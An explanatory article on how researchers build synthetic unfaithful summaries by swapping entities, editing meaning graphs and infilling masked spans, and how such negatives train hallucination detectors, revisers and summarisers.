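# Synthetic hallucinations for faithful summarisation: making false summaries by entity swapping and span infilling, and training on them

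## What an unfaithful summary is, and why errors are manufactured

Automatic summarisation uses software to condense a text into a shorter one that keeps its main points. Extractive systems copy the most important sentences from the text. Abstractive systems write new sentences, and today they are nearly always language models, which generate text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Because abstractive systems reword the original, a fluent summary can contain a name, figure or event that the original does not support. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the early work, reports that up to 30% of summaries from the models of that time contained such errors.

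Synthetic hallucinations are errors of this kind that researchers make on purpose. They take a summary they believe is correct and replace a name or number in it (an entity swap), or blank out a phrase and have a language model fill the gap with something else (span infilling). They can then use the false summary as a training example for a detector that judges whether a text supports a summary, a reviser that rewrites faulty summaries, or the summarisation model itself.

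### Faithful and true

The source is the text that a system has to summarise. The reference is the summary that comes with the source in a dataset; people usually wrote it, and researchers usually treat it as correct, though references have errors of their own. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and a hallucination is any content in a summary that the source does not support. An invented example will serve from here on:

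> **Source:** Leeds council voted on Tuesday to spend £4.2m on a tram study. Bradford turned down a similar plan in 2019.
>
> **Reference:** Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study.

Changing one word of the reference is enough to make it unfaithful, and the new word can come from two places.

| Kind of error | Corrupted summary | Where the wrong name comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic | Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study. | The source, where Bradford did something else |
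| Extrinsic | Sheffield council approved £4.2m for a tram study. | Outside the source |

A summary is faithful if its source text supports it, whether or not it is true. If Sheffield council had approved the same sum for a tram study in the same week, the Sheffield summary would be true but still unfaithful. If the real sum was £2.4m and a reporter mistyped it in the article, the reference summary would repeat the mistake and be faithful but false. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, found a real example of a true but unfaithful addition in a model's summary of a football story, which named "Wayne Rooney" although the article didn't give his first name. They labelled such additions "world knowledge" rather than errors if Wikipedia confirmed them.

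Human writers add true background that is not in the source often enough to lower their faithfulness scores. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, checked plain-language summaries of scientific papers against the papers alone. On a scale where 1 means that the source supports every claim, the human summaries scored 0.689 and those of five language models averaged 0.741. The human score recovered once the checking programs could also consult the web. A low faithfulness score can therefore reflect helpful explanation as well as invention. Whether added background is acceptable depends on the use; a hospital that wants a summary of one patient's notes has little use for true facts from elsewhere.

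These terms are used in different ways. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply "hallucination" to any false or illogical text, with or without a source, which is broader than the sense used here. Definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" vary too. Huang and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, but their own example shows how hard that test is to apply. The article reports a magnitude-4.8 earthquake in northern Italy with no immediate reports of injuries, and mentions an older, deadly one in the central Abruzzo region. The bad summary describes an earthquake in central Italy that killed at least seven people. They class "central" as intrinsic and the deaths as extrinsic, yet the deaths seem to conflict with an article that had no reports of injuries. This report instead classifies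 errors by where the wrong material came from, which is clearer in this case. "Central" is intrinsic because it is in the article, attached to the wrong earthquake, and the seven deaths are extrinsic because they are not in the article. This distinction also suits the subject, since anyone who manufactures an error has to get the wrong material from somewhere.

### Datasets and measures

Three collections of sources and references turn up again and again in this research.

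- **CNN/DailyMail** holds roughly 300,000 news articles from the two outlets, with the bullet-point highlights that editors wrote for each article as the reference. The highlights stay close to the wording of the article.
- **XSum** holds about 227,000 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. That sentence rewords the article heavily, which makes the dataset a harder test of faithfulness.
- **MIMIC-III** holds anonymised records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. For summarisation, researchers take a patient's notes as the source and the doctor's short account of the stay, from the discharge summary, as the reference.

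Four measures also recur.

- **Balanced accuracy** scores a detector by averaging the share of faithful summaries that it passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches, so a detector that passes everything gets 50% however rare the errors are.
- **BERTScore** rates the similarity of two texts by matching each word to its nearest counterpart in the other text, using numerical representations of words in context from the language model BERT.
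- **Entailment score** is the probability, according to a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, that the summary follows from the source.
- **Entity hallucination rate** is the share of the names, numbers and technical terms in a summary that do not occur in the source.

All four measures have blind spots, and the tram example shows a large one. The Sheffield summary has two entities, Sheffield and £4.2m, and one of them is missing from the source, so its entity hallucination rate is 50%. The Bradford summary is just as wrong, but its rate is zero because all its entities appear in the source. Entailment models ought to do better, but Huang and colleagues report that these models tend to rely on shared wording, and six of the eight words in the Bradford summary occur in the source. The same survey cites a comparison on XSum in which measures like BERTScore, even after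 tuning, correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at no more than 0.5.

### How often current models get it wrong

The best recent figures for news come from Liu and colleagues, who asked five language models to summarise sets of articles about the same event using only information from those articles. Four automatic checkers split each summary into single claims and looked for support in the articles alone. Averaged over the checkers, the score was 0.763 for GPT-5.4, 0.758 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.745 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Taken at face value, these scores mean that about a quarter of the claims had no support.

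That is probably too high. The human-written summaries of the same articles scored only 0.816, and it is hard to believe that nearly a fifth of their content is unsupported, so some of the shortfall must come from the checkers' mistakes. The gap of about six points between the human and model summaries is safer to rely on than either score.

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, counts whole summaries instead of claims. In the late 2025 version of its public leaderboard, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Several more capable models did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

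These numbers are hard to reconcile. If a summary made ten claims and each had an independent one-in-four chance of lacking support, only about 6% of summaries would be free of error, whereas Vectara's detector passes close to nine in ten. The models and articles differ, but a discrepancy of that size most likely comes from how errors were detected. Vectara's researchers said they built a second, different judge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* because current detection methods are limited. A figure from web search falls in between. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the pages cited for it.

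The rate is therefore uncertain, but current models clearly still make these errors, and some look much like a swapped name or number. Liu and colleagues also asked the five models to write an abstract of the paper itself, which none of them could have seen in training, and found eight errors. Gemini replaced the name of one checking method, FaStFact, with "FactCheck". Claude gave the number of linguistic metrics as eight instead of seven, and named the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators. GPT wrote "verbosity bias" instead of "position bias". The other four errors, including two reversed findings, were of a different type that swapping a single name would not produce.

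### Why references alone do not teach the difference

The standard way to train a summariser is to show it sources with their references and adjust it so that each reference becomes more probable. For a source *x* and a reference made up of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training minimises the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word, given the source and the reference up to that point. Only the reference's own words appear in the formula. Whatever probability the model does not give to the correct word must go to other words, and the loss is the same wherever it goes.

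Suppose that two models have read the tram story and are about to generate the first word of a summary. Their probabilities (also invented) are these:

| First word | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Councillors | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Bradford | 0.01 | 0.30 |

"Councillors in Leeds approved a tram study" would be a good summary, so Model A nearly always starts with an acceptable word, while Model B starts with the wrong city three times in ten. Both models have the same loss on "Leeds", −log 0.60, or about 0.51, and training on this example pushes both to raise that word's probability. The example contains no information that "Bradford" is a worse choice than "Councillors".

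Over hundreds of thousands of examples, a model does learn indirectly that the city which acted is usually the one in the summary. Otherwise far more of its summaries would be wrong. But it learns this only weakly, because it is never shown a summary labelled as wrong. Cao and Wang argue that maximising the likelihood of reference summaries does not guarantee that a model can tell them from incorrect text. They proposed adding unfaithful summaries to the training data as negatives (examples to avoid), alongside the references as positives.

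Older ways of scoring summaries do not make up for this. They count the words and short phrases a summary shares with the reference, and the Bradford summary shares seven words out of eight. In an even starker example from Huang and colleagues, a sentence about being on holiday in Hawaii and the same sentence with "not" in it overlap almost completely but have opposite meanings.

### Why not collect real errors?

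Models' own unfaithful summaries are the obvious source of negative examples for training, but people have to identify them first. To confirm that a summary is faithful, a reader has to check every claim against the whole source. For a hospital stay, that can mean a thick file of notes and a reader with medical training. Huang and colleagues describe such labels as extremely expensive and time-consuming.

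Cao and Wang labelled errors by hand on a small scale. They took 150 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail and generated two summaries of each, using models built on BART and PEGASUS, two language models then widely used for summarisation. They hired two fluent English speakers with long experience of this work to mark the faulty spans, and the two met after every 50 items to settle their disagreements. This produced 600 labelled summaries, while the two datasets contain hundreds of thousands of references. Agreement between the annotators was modest, with a kappa of 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail (0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement). The work was still useful because it showed which errors were common. On XSum, 58.7% of the BART summaries and 44.0% of the PEGASUS ones had at least one extrinsic error.

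Labels for a whole summary are quicker to collect than marked spans, but annotators may not apply the usual rule that a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*. They had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human verdict on the summary with the lowest sentence score, which should decide the verdict under the rule, and with the average score. The human verdicts tracked the average more closely for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Annotators seem to accept a summary as faithful if most of it is right.

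That comparison depends on the language models being decent judges, so the manual check that followed is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues picked out summaries that people had labelled faithful but that all five models had flagged for at least one bad sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on one benchmark of CNN/DailyMail articles, and 40% on a companion benchmark drawn from other datasets. An annotator reread 28 of the flagged sentences from the second benchmark and found that 22 were unsupported. The sample is small, but a detector trained on labels like these would learn to miss the error that matters here, one wrong name in an otherwise good summary.

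Manufacturing the error avoids most of this. Whoever replaces "Leeds" with "Bradford" knows, without reading the source, that the new summary is wrong, which word is wrong and what it should be. A program can do the same for every reference in a dataset, and several times for a reference with several names. A detector needs only the label. A reviser can train on the corrupted sentence as its input and the original as the answer. A summariser can learn from the comparison between "Leeds" and "Bradford", which the ordinary loss leaves out. Contrastive training is the general term for methods that train a model to treat positives and negatives more differently.

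The label depends on the reference being correct. Huang and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2021, when the first detectors of this kind had just appeared. Summaries made by altering a human sentence differ from those that models generate, and they judged that detectors trained on the altered summaries had very limited effect on real output. Much of the later work on swapping and infilling is an attempt to make the false summaries more like the ones models generate.

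## Swapping names and numbers

An entity swap takes five steps. Applied to the tram reference, "Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study", they go like this:

1. Run a named-entity tagger over the reference and the source. A tagger is a program that finds names, dates and quantities and gives each one a type. In the reference it should find a place (Leeds) and a sum of money (£4.2m). The source also has a second place (Bradford) and two dates (Tuesday and 2019).
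2. Choose an entity in the reference, here Leeds.
3. Draw a replacement, here Bradford.
4. Write it in, which gives "Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study".
5. Record that the new summary is unfaithful, that the error occupies its first eight characters, and that "Leeds" stood there before.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) used records of this kind to turn a dataset with one label per sentence into one that marks which words are wrong. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the replacement name or number, which largely determines how convincing the error is.

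### FactCC's procedure

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a detector called FactCC on swaps and a few other edits. They had studied the output of summarisers of the time and found that most errors involved a wrong name, number or pronoun. Wrong negations and violations of common sense were rarer.

Their procedure corrupts sentences from the source instead of references. It therefore needs nothing but a collection of articles, and its correct examples start from safe ground, since an article supports its own sentences. They thought this close enough to real summaries because the systems of 2019 mostly paraphrased single sentences. It runs as follows:

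1. From each article, pick a sentence at random and store it with the article as a correct example.
2. Translate the sentence into another language (they used French, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and back into English. Store the paraphrase as correct too.
3. Go through everything stored so far and try four edits on each sentence, storing each result as a separate incorrect example. The edits are to swap a name for another name in the article, swap a number for another number in the article, swap a pronoun for another of the same grammatical kind, and add or remove "not" at an auxiliary verb such as "was" or "has".
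4. Add noise to all the examples, correct and incorrect, by doubling or deleting words at random.

Here is what it could do with the first sentence of the tram story:

| Edit | Result | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Leeds council voted on Tuesday to spend £4.2m on a tram study. | Correct |
| Paraphrase | Leeds council decided on Tuesday that it would spend £4.2m on a tram study. | Correct |
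| Name swap | Bradford council voted on Tuesday to spend £4.2m on a tram study. | Incorrect |
| Number swap | Leeds council voted on Tuesday to spend 2019 on a tram study. | Incorrect |
| Negation of the paraphrase | Leeds council decided on Tuesday that it would not spend £4.2m on a tram study. | Incorrect |
| Noise alone | Leeds council voted voted on Tuesday to spend £4.2m on tram study. | Correct |

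The original sentence has no auxiliary verb, so it can be negated only after the paraphrase adds "would". Neither version has a gendered pronoun to swap. In one of the published examples, a pronoun swap changes "his estranged wife" to "your estranged wife". The noise imitates the glitches of real summarisers. It is added to both correct and incorrect sentences, so a doubled word doesn't indicate whether a sentence is correct.

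Kryściński and colleagues made 1,003,355 examples this way from CNN/DailyMail articles, and 50.2% of them were incorrect. They also recorded where in the article each sentence came from and where the edit was made, so that a second version of the detector could learn to identify both places.

### Does the replacement have to be the same type?

FactCC sorts entities into only two groups, names and numbers, and counts dates as numbers, so a swap can produce "Spend 2019 on a tram study". People, places and institutions all count as names, which is how "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux" in another published example. Readers can tell this is wrong without seeing the article, and a detector trained on many such sentences may learn to spot odd English instead of checking the source. An error like "Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study" reads normally, so a detector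 can only catch it by comparing it with the source.

Some coarse swaps are more plausible than this. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether language models score a correct summary higher than a false one, and its results suggest that FactCC's kind of false summary is somewhat plausible to the models.

Cao and Wang tightened the rule in a method they call SwapEnt. It replaces each entity in the reference with a random entity of the same type from the source, and makes a separate negative for each swap. In their example, the place where an emaciated owl was found changes from Flintshire to Bettisfield. They made 438,003 negatives for XSum, about two per reference, and 1,617,764 for CNN/DailyMail, nearly six per reference. CNN/DailyMail has more per reference because its references are longer and have more names to swap.

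The cleanest test of whether type matters comes from Rajagopal, Shakeri and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a summariser on ordinary references together with corrupted ones, and marked the corrupted ones with the instruction "generate a wrong summary". In one version any entity could replace any other, so that a bus driver named Philip became "US Chamber of Commerce". In another the types had to match, and Philip became "Norton". They then measured the share of the summariser's output that an entailment model accepted as supported, averaged over five training runs:

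| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References only | 61.0% | 10.2% |
| With swaps of any type | 62.3% | 10.8% |
| With swaps of the same type | 63.9% | 11.9% |

Matching the type helped slightly on both datasets. A third version replaced nouns with broader ones, such as "bus" with "vehicle", which should not make a summary false, yet it improved the score by 3.2 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.0 on XSum. Some of the benefit of the swaps may therefore come from more varied training examples rather than from the errors themselves.

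Cao and Wang's comparison of SwapEnt with FactCC-style negatives was even less decisive. Under contrastive training, SwapEnt did better in all four comparisons on a question-based measure of summaries, but by at most 0.16 points. Under an alternative training method, it did worse in three of the four. The FactCC-style negatives also included pronoun and negation edits, so the two sets differed in more than entity type. Same-type swaps look like the better default, though mostly because they are harder to spot without the source.

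Matching types requires a tagger that recognises the relevant types. A general-purpose tagger looks for people, places and organisations, which are rarely the important entities in a chemistry abstract or a hospital record. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a separate tagger for each field. For hospital records, the tagger recognised patients' problems, tests and treatments, so that a treatment could replace only another treatment. Even so, they describe entity swapping as "indiscriminate and random" compared with a language model's choice of replacement.

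### Where the replacement comes from

A program can draw the replacement from the source, which gives an intrinsic error, or from the whole collection of articles, which usually gives an extrinsic one. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) made both kinds in *GO FIGURE* to test measures of faithfulness, reasoning that a good measure should fall as the number of errors in a summary rises. For intrinsic errors, they listed every distinct entity in the summary's own source, sorted by type. For extrinsic errors, they did the same for all the sources in the dataset. They then swapped a random entity in the reference summary for another of the same type from the list.

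One of their reference summaries describes a meeting between the "Irish Taoiseach", Leo Varadkar, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The intrinsic version changes this to "Canadian Taoiseach" and the extrinsic one to "French Taoiseach". Both follow the same-type rule because they replace one nationality with another, but only Ireland calls its head of government the Taoiseach. The tagger's entity types are too broad to prevent such mismatches.

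Combining the two choices gives these results for the tram reference:

| Entity and rule | Drawn from the source | Drawn from the whole collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds, same type | Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study. | Sheffield council approved £4.2m for a tram study. |
| Leeds, any name | Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study. | Wayne Rooney council approved £4.2m for a tram study. |
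| £4.2m, same type | (no other sum to use) | Leeds council approved £310,000 for a tram study. |
| £4.2m, any number | Leeds council approved 2019 for a tram study. | Leeds council approved 40% for a tram study. |

Short texts and strict rules often leave a program with nothing to swap. When Gabriel and colleagues set their program to make one entity error in each XSum reference, it averaged 0.59, and about four references in ten came out unchanged. When set to three errors, it averaged 1.61. The longer CNN/DailyMail references offered more to swap, but the averages were still only 0.75 and 2.17. A researcher who takes the setting as the true number of errors will overestimate how corrupt the data is.

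Drawing names from the whole collection largely avoids the shortage, but the new name might also be in the source, in which case the error is not extrinsic. Rajagopal and colleagues prevented this by accepting only names absent from the article. Drawing names from the source can never produce an extrinsic error, which was the more common kind in the summaries Cao and Wang labelled. They therefore used SwapEnt only for intrinsic errors and span infilling for extrinsic ones.

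The program can draw replacement names uniformly, giving each distinct name the same chance, or in proportion to how often each name occurs. If a collection mentions London 5,000 times and 5,000 villages once each, a uniform draw picks London about once in 5,000 swaps, while a weighted draw picks it half the time. Gabriel and colleagues drew from lists of unique entities, which suggests a uniform draw. Adams and colleagues write only that they sample from the entire corpus, which could mean either.

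Uniform draws fill the negatives with obscure names, so a detector trained on them might learn to treat any rare name as an error. Weighted draws favour familiar names, which are probably closer to the ones a language model hallucinates. But the same names recur often, so the detector might instead learn to treat frequent replacements, such as London, as errors.

Both kinds of draw ignore the summary's topic, so a random name from a news archive may come from a football report when the summary is about local politics. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes swaps as the simplest way to make and control hallucinations, but notes that the resulting text can be clumsy and easy to detect. It draws replacements from a distractor set of related entities instead.

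Finally, a training set needs some summaries without errors. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) describes a corrector trained on CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. Half of them had one entity replaced with another of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. The other half were unchanged, because many real summaries are correct and a corrector has to learn not to edit them.

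### What a swap cannot produce

A swap puts one wrong name or number into an otherwise correct sentence. Many real errors are different:

- "Leeds council turned down a £4.2m tram study." The name and the sum are right, but the verb belongs to Bradford.
- "Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study after a public consultation." The consultation is an invention.
- "Bradford's refusal of a tram plan led Leeds council to fund its own £4.2m study." Every name and number is in the source, and no single word is wrong, but the source does not say that one decision caused the other.

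Goyal and Durrett cite a real CNN/DailyMail summary that described two Delaware boys as in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands". The boys were in hospital after a trip to the islands. The summariser had merged two facts and lost the connection between them, and most of the errors in the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Goyal and Durrett examined were of this general sort. When they looked for similar errors in data made with FactCC's edits, nearly all those that misused source material to describe an event came from pronoun swaps.

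In the summaries Cao and Wang labelled by hand, a little over 55% of the intrinsic errors contained a named entity. That is a rough upper limit on the share that name swapping could imitate, since the rest had no name to swap. Some of the 55% must be like the Delaware sentence, where the place name is real but its role is wrong.

Kryściński and colleagues found the same limit when they examined their detector's mistakes. Most involved violations of common sense, which people notice at once but are hard to write as an editing rule. The detector also missed errors that span two summary sentences, such as events in the wrong order, because it reads one summary sentence at a time.

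Adding more rules helps a little. Gabriel and colleagues replaced adjectives with their opposites, so that a warning about "powerful" painkillers became one about "weak" painkillers. Their negation rule also handled verb tense and worked on sentences without an auxiliary verb, so it could produce "Leeds council did not approve £4.2m for a tram study". These edits still change only one word or phrase in a sentence.

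### Editing the meaning instead of the words

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFact*, tried to reach more kinds of error by editing a diagram of what the sentence means. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that turns a sentence into a graph. The nodes are things and actions, and the labelled links between them give their roles. A simplified graph of the tram reference would be:

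```
approve
  who:      council (name: Leeds)
  what:     £4.2m
  purpose:  study (of: trams)
```

One model turns the reference into a graph, a program changes the graph, and a second model writes a new sentence from the changed graph. Because the second model writes the whole sentence, the grammar can adjust to the change.

The program makes five kinds of error. The tram reference is too simple to illustrate some of them, so suppose it read "Leeds council approved £4.2m on Tuesday for a tram study, after Bradford turned down a similar plan". The last column shows each kind's share of the errors in the finished dataset.

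| Kind of error | Change to the graph | Possible result | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicate | Negate an action or replace it with its opposite | Leeds council rejected £4.2m on Tuesday for a tram study, after… | 35.9% |
| Entity | Replace a name or quantity with another from the source, or exchange who acts and who is acted on | Bradford council approved £4.2m on Tuesday for a tram study, after… | 33.8% |
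| Circumstance | Change a time or place, or make a possibility more certain | Leeds council approved £4.2m in 2019 for a tram study, after… | 10.6% |
| Discourse link | Reverse the order of events, or cause and effect | …for a tram study, before Bradford turned down a similar plan. | 3.7% |
| Out of article | Bring in a name, time or place that is not in the source | Sheffield council approved £4.2m on Tuesday for a tram study, after… | 16.2% |

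Of the edits, exchanging the roles goes furthest beyond a swap. It turns "Leeds outbid Bradford" into "Bradford outbid Leeds", where both names are correct but the relation between them is wrong. It can also produce nonsense, such as "£4.2m approved Leeds council" from the tram reference. Making a possibility more certain is also useful. In one published example, removing only the concept "consider" from the graph left a summary in which Donald Trump said he would fire the special counsel Robert Mueller.

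Qiu and colleagues' sentences read better than FactCC's, though not very well. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate 200 summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, and theirs averaged 3.01 and FactCC's 2.24. Part of that gap may be because FactCC deliberately duplicates and deletes words.

They also tested what each of the five kinds of error contributed by leaving out one at a time and retraining their detector. With all five, its balanced accuracy averaged 68.2% over CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries. It fell least, to 66.5%, without entity errors, which ordinary swaps already provide, and most, to 63.4%, without discourse-link errors. The discourse-link result is clear on CNN/DailyMail, where accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.0%, but the drop on XSum is within the margin of error. The result also rests on a few hundred training examples at most, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

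The method depends on the two models that translate between text and graph, and most of its output is discarded. Qiu and colleagues produced 141,570 false summaries, but fewer than 8,000 remained in the finished dataset after they filtered out those too close in meaning to the reference or too far from the article. Some doubtful cases are hard to avoid. In one of their examples, the reference says that the tennis player Martina Hingis "has ended" a two-year ban, and the false summary says that she "began" one. The article arguably supports the false summary too, since it describes her suspension.

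Graph edits produce some of the errors that swaps miss, such as reversed roles and reversed causes, but they can only alter what the reference already contains. The program can reverse a cause that is in the graph, but it has no rule for adding one between two unconnected decisions. It still can't add the public consultation in Leeds, because its out-of-article edits change names, times and places, and the graph has no node for a consultation to replace.

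## Masking spans and letting a model fill them

In span infilling, a language model writes the new text, so it can add content that swaps and graph edits cannot, such as a public consultation that never happened. The result is usually good English, but it is hard to get text that is false and still looks like a summary of that particular source.

### Models trained to restore missing text

Most infilling methods use BART or T5, two language models trained to reconstruct damaged text. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) took text from news, books and web pages, replaced each of the spans they removed with a single blank, and trained the model to write out the original. The spans averaged three tokens (words or pieces of words), but their lengths varied and some blanks were inserted where no text was missing, so the model also had to learn how much text each blank replaced. For the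 full-size model, they masked 30% of the tokens in each document and shuffled its sentences.

T5 is trained similarly. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes dropping 15% of the tokens at random. In its example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" becomes "Thank you ____ me to your party ____ week". T5 then generates only the missing pieces, "for inviting" and "last", which takes less computation than generating the whole sentence.

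This training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the original words. If the surrounding text doesn't determine what those words were, the model does best by spreading its probability over everything plausible. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) gives the example of a sentence about someone's birth. A model without the source gives roughly the same probability to every month, while a model given the birth date puts nearly all of it on one month. So the first model will write a real month in the right place, but it will be the wrong month about eleven times in twelve.

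Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, put the same contrast into two formulas. For an entity *e*, the rest of the summary *c* and the source *S*:

prior probability = P(*e* | *c*)

posterior probability = P(*e* | *c*, *S*)

If the entity has several words, each probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, taken in order. Here is how the two might look for the first word of "____ council approved £4.2m for a tram study" (the numbers are invented):

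| Word in the blank | Prior (source hidden) | Posterior (source shown) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edinburgh | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Leeds | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Sheffield | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Bradford | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The sentence reads well with any of the four cities. A model sampling from the prior will write something other than "Leeds" nine times in ten, while one sampling from the posterior will rarely do so.

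A model that can't see the source may still fill a blank correctly. The blank in "the Canadian prime minister, Justin ____" has one obvious answer, which a language model can supply from its training. Models also add true facts that the source lacks. Cao, Dong and Cheung checked the entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and found 862 that came from outside the source, 441 of which they could confirm online. BART had the articles when it wrote those summaries, so the share of additions that are true may well be lower when a model fills blanks without the source.

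### Filling the gap without the source

Cao and Wang used BART to make extrinsic errors, which their entity swaps could not produce. Their method, MaskEnt, treats each named entity in the reference as follows:

1. Replace the entity with a blank.
2. Give the sentence to BART, without the source and without any extra training, and sample three versions.
3. Keep a version only if it contains at least one entity that is in neither the source nor the reference.

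In an example about an owl, BART filled the blank left by "Flintshire" with "a field in South Yorkshire". BART was chosen because it can fill a single blank with any number of words.

The rule in step 3 checks whether the filled text is new to the source, not whether it is false. Suppose the blank covers "Leeds" in the tram reference. The rule correctly keeps "Sheffield" and rejects "Leeds". It also rejects "Bradford", which makes the summary false but is already in the source. This does little harm, since entity swaps can produce that kind of error. A bigger problem is that the rule would accept true background information, such as Wayne Rooney's first name, as a negative.

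The rule also seems to reject most of BART's samples. SwapEnt made 438,003 negatives for XSum, one per entity, which suggests that MaskEnt started with at least that many entities and about 1.3 million samples. It kept 360,795, or at most 27%. Many of the rejected samples probably restored the original name, repeated one from the article or used a phrase with no name in it.

MaskRel, their second method, blanks out two linked parts of the sentence at once. A program called a dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, so in the tram reference "council" is linked to "approved" as its subject. MaskRel blanks both ends of a link, and if one end belongs to a noun phrase that contains a name, it blanks the whole phrase. The tram reference could become "____ ____ £4.2m for a tram study", and BART could fill it in as "Network Rail refused £4.2m for a tram study". In the owl summary,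 "emaciated in Flintshire" became "dead in London".

MaskRel also takes three samples, but keeps those with a new relation between two words instead of a new name. A relation counts as new if neither the source nor the reference has the same two words, or synonyms of them, in that relation. The samples it keeps can therefore contain errors about what happened as well as about who or where.

Adams and colleagues adapted masking to medical and scientific text. They masked noun phrases and filled them with SciFive, a version of T5 trained on biomedical papers. Each fill had to be at least as long as the phrase it replaced, so the model could not shrink a detailed diagnosis to a single word.

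The main weakness of blind filling, which Cao and Wang acknowledge, is that the new text can drift away from the article's topic. A summariser can then recognise the negative too easily and learn little from it.

Some hallucination detectors are still trained on text that models generated with the evidence hidden. Of the seven detection methods compared in *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), AlignScore was trained partly on negatives made by masking and infilling, and PsiloQA was trained on answers that language models gave to questions about Wikipedia without access to the relevant text.

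### A label for every word

MaskEnt changes one place at a time, so the error's location is easy to record. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, changed many places at once and worked out the labels afterwards. In each XSum reference, they masked a randomly chosen share of the words, between 0 and 40%. They also replaced up to 20% of the words with random ones and inserted extra masks. BART then turned the damaged text back into a fluent sentence, again without access to the source.

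To find out which words BART had changed, they computed the edit distance between the new sentence and the reference. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Any word that has to be deleted or substituted to get back to the reference receives the label 1, for hallucinated, and every other word receives 0. If BART turned the tram reference into "Leeds councillors approved £6m for a new tram study", the labels would be:

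| Leeds | councillors | approved | £6m | for | a | new | tram | study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label on "£6m" is right, but the one on "councillors" is wrong because the source says that the council voted. Edit distance finds differences in wording, even when the reworded phrase is just as faithful as the original. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are not always correct, but found them good enough to train a useful detector.

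The labels also depend on a correct starting text. Zhou and colleagues tried corrupting summaries written by a BART summariser instead of the references, and their detector became much worse. They blame the summariser's own hallucinations. If infilling leaves a hallucinated word unchanged, that word gets the label 0.

More recent work avoids reconstructing the labels. In *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a language model proposes small replacements, and a program applies them and records exactly which characters changed.

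### Letting the model read the source

Cao and Wang addressed topic drift by giving the model the source article. In their RegenEnt method, a trained summariser reads the whole article and the reference summary up to a named entity, then writes the rest. It picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, using just enough of them to cover 70% of the probability, which allows some variation but excludes very unlikely words. The summariser writes three endings for each entity, and the method keeps those that introduce an entity found in neither the source nor the reference.

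RegenRel does the same with linked words. It cuts the reference before whichever of the two comes first, and keeps endings that contain a new link. The two methods cut the owl summary in different places:

| Method | Last words kept from the reference | What the summariser added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RegenEnt | "found emaciated in" | Nottinghamshire as the place, and a wildlife centre where the owl is recovering |
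| RegenRel | "found" | A disused coal mine as the place, and RSPCA care in Somerset |

Both are still about a rescued owl, and the second invents a setting that no swap would produce. The position of the cut determines how much of the reference is kept. In the tram reference, nothing comes before "Leeds", so if the cut is there, the summariser writes an entirely new summary. Cutting before "£4.2m" leaves "Leeds council approved", which the summariser might continue with "a tram study after a public consultation".

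That would be the kind of error that swapping misses, but RegenEnt would discard it because it contains no new name. RegenRel could keep it, but could also keep "Leeds council approved money for research into trams", which is faithful even though it links words in a new way.

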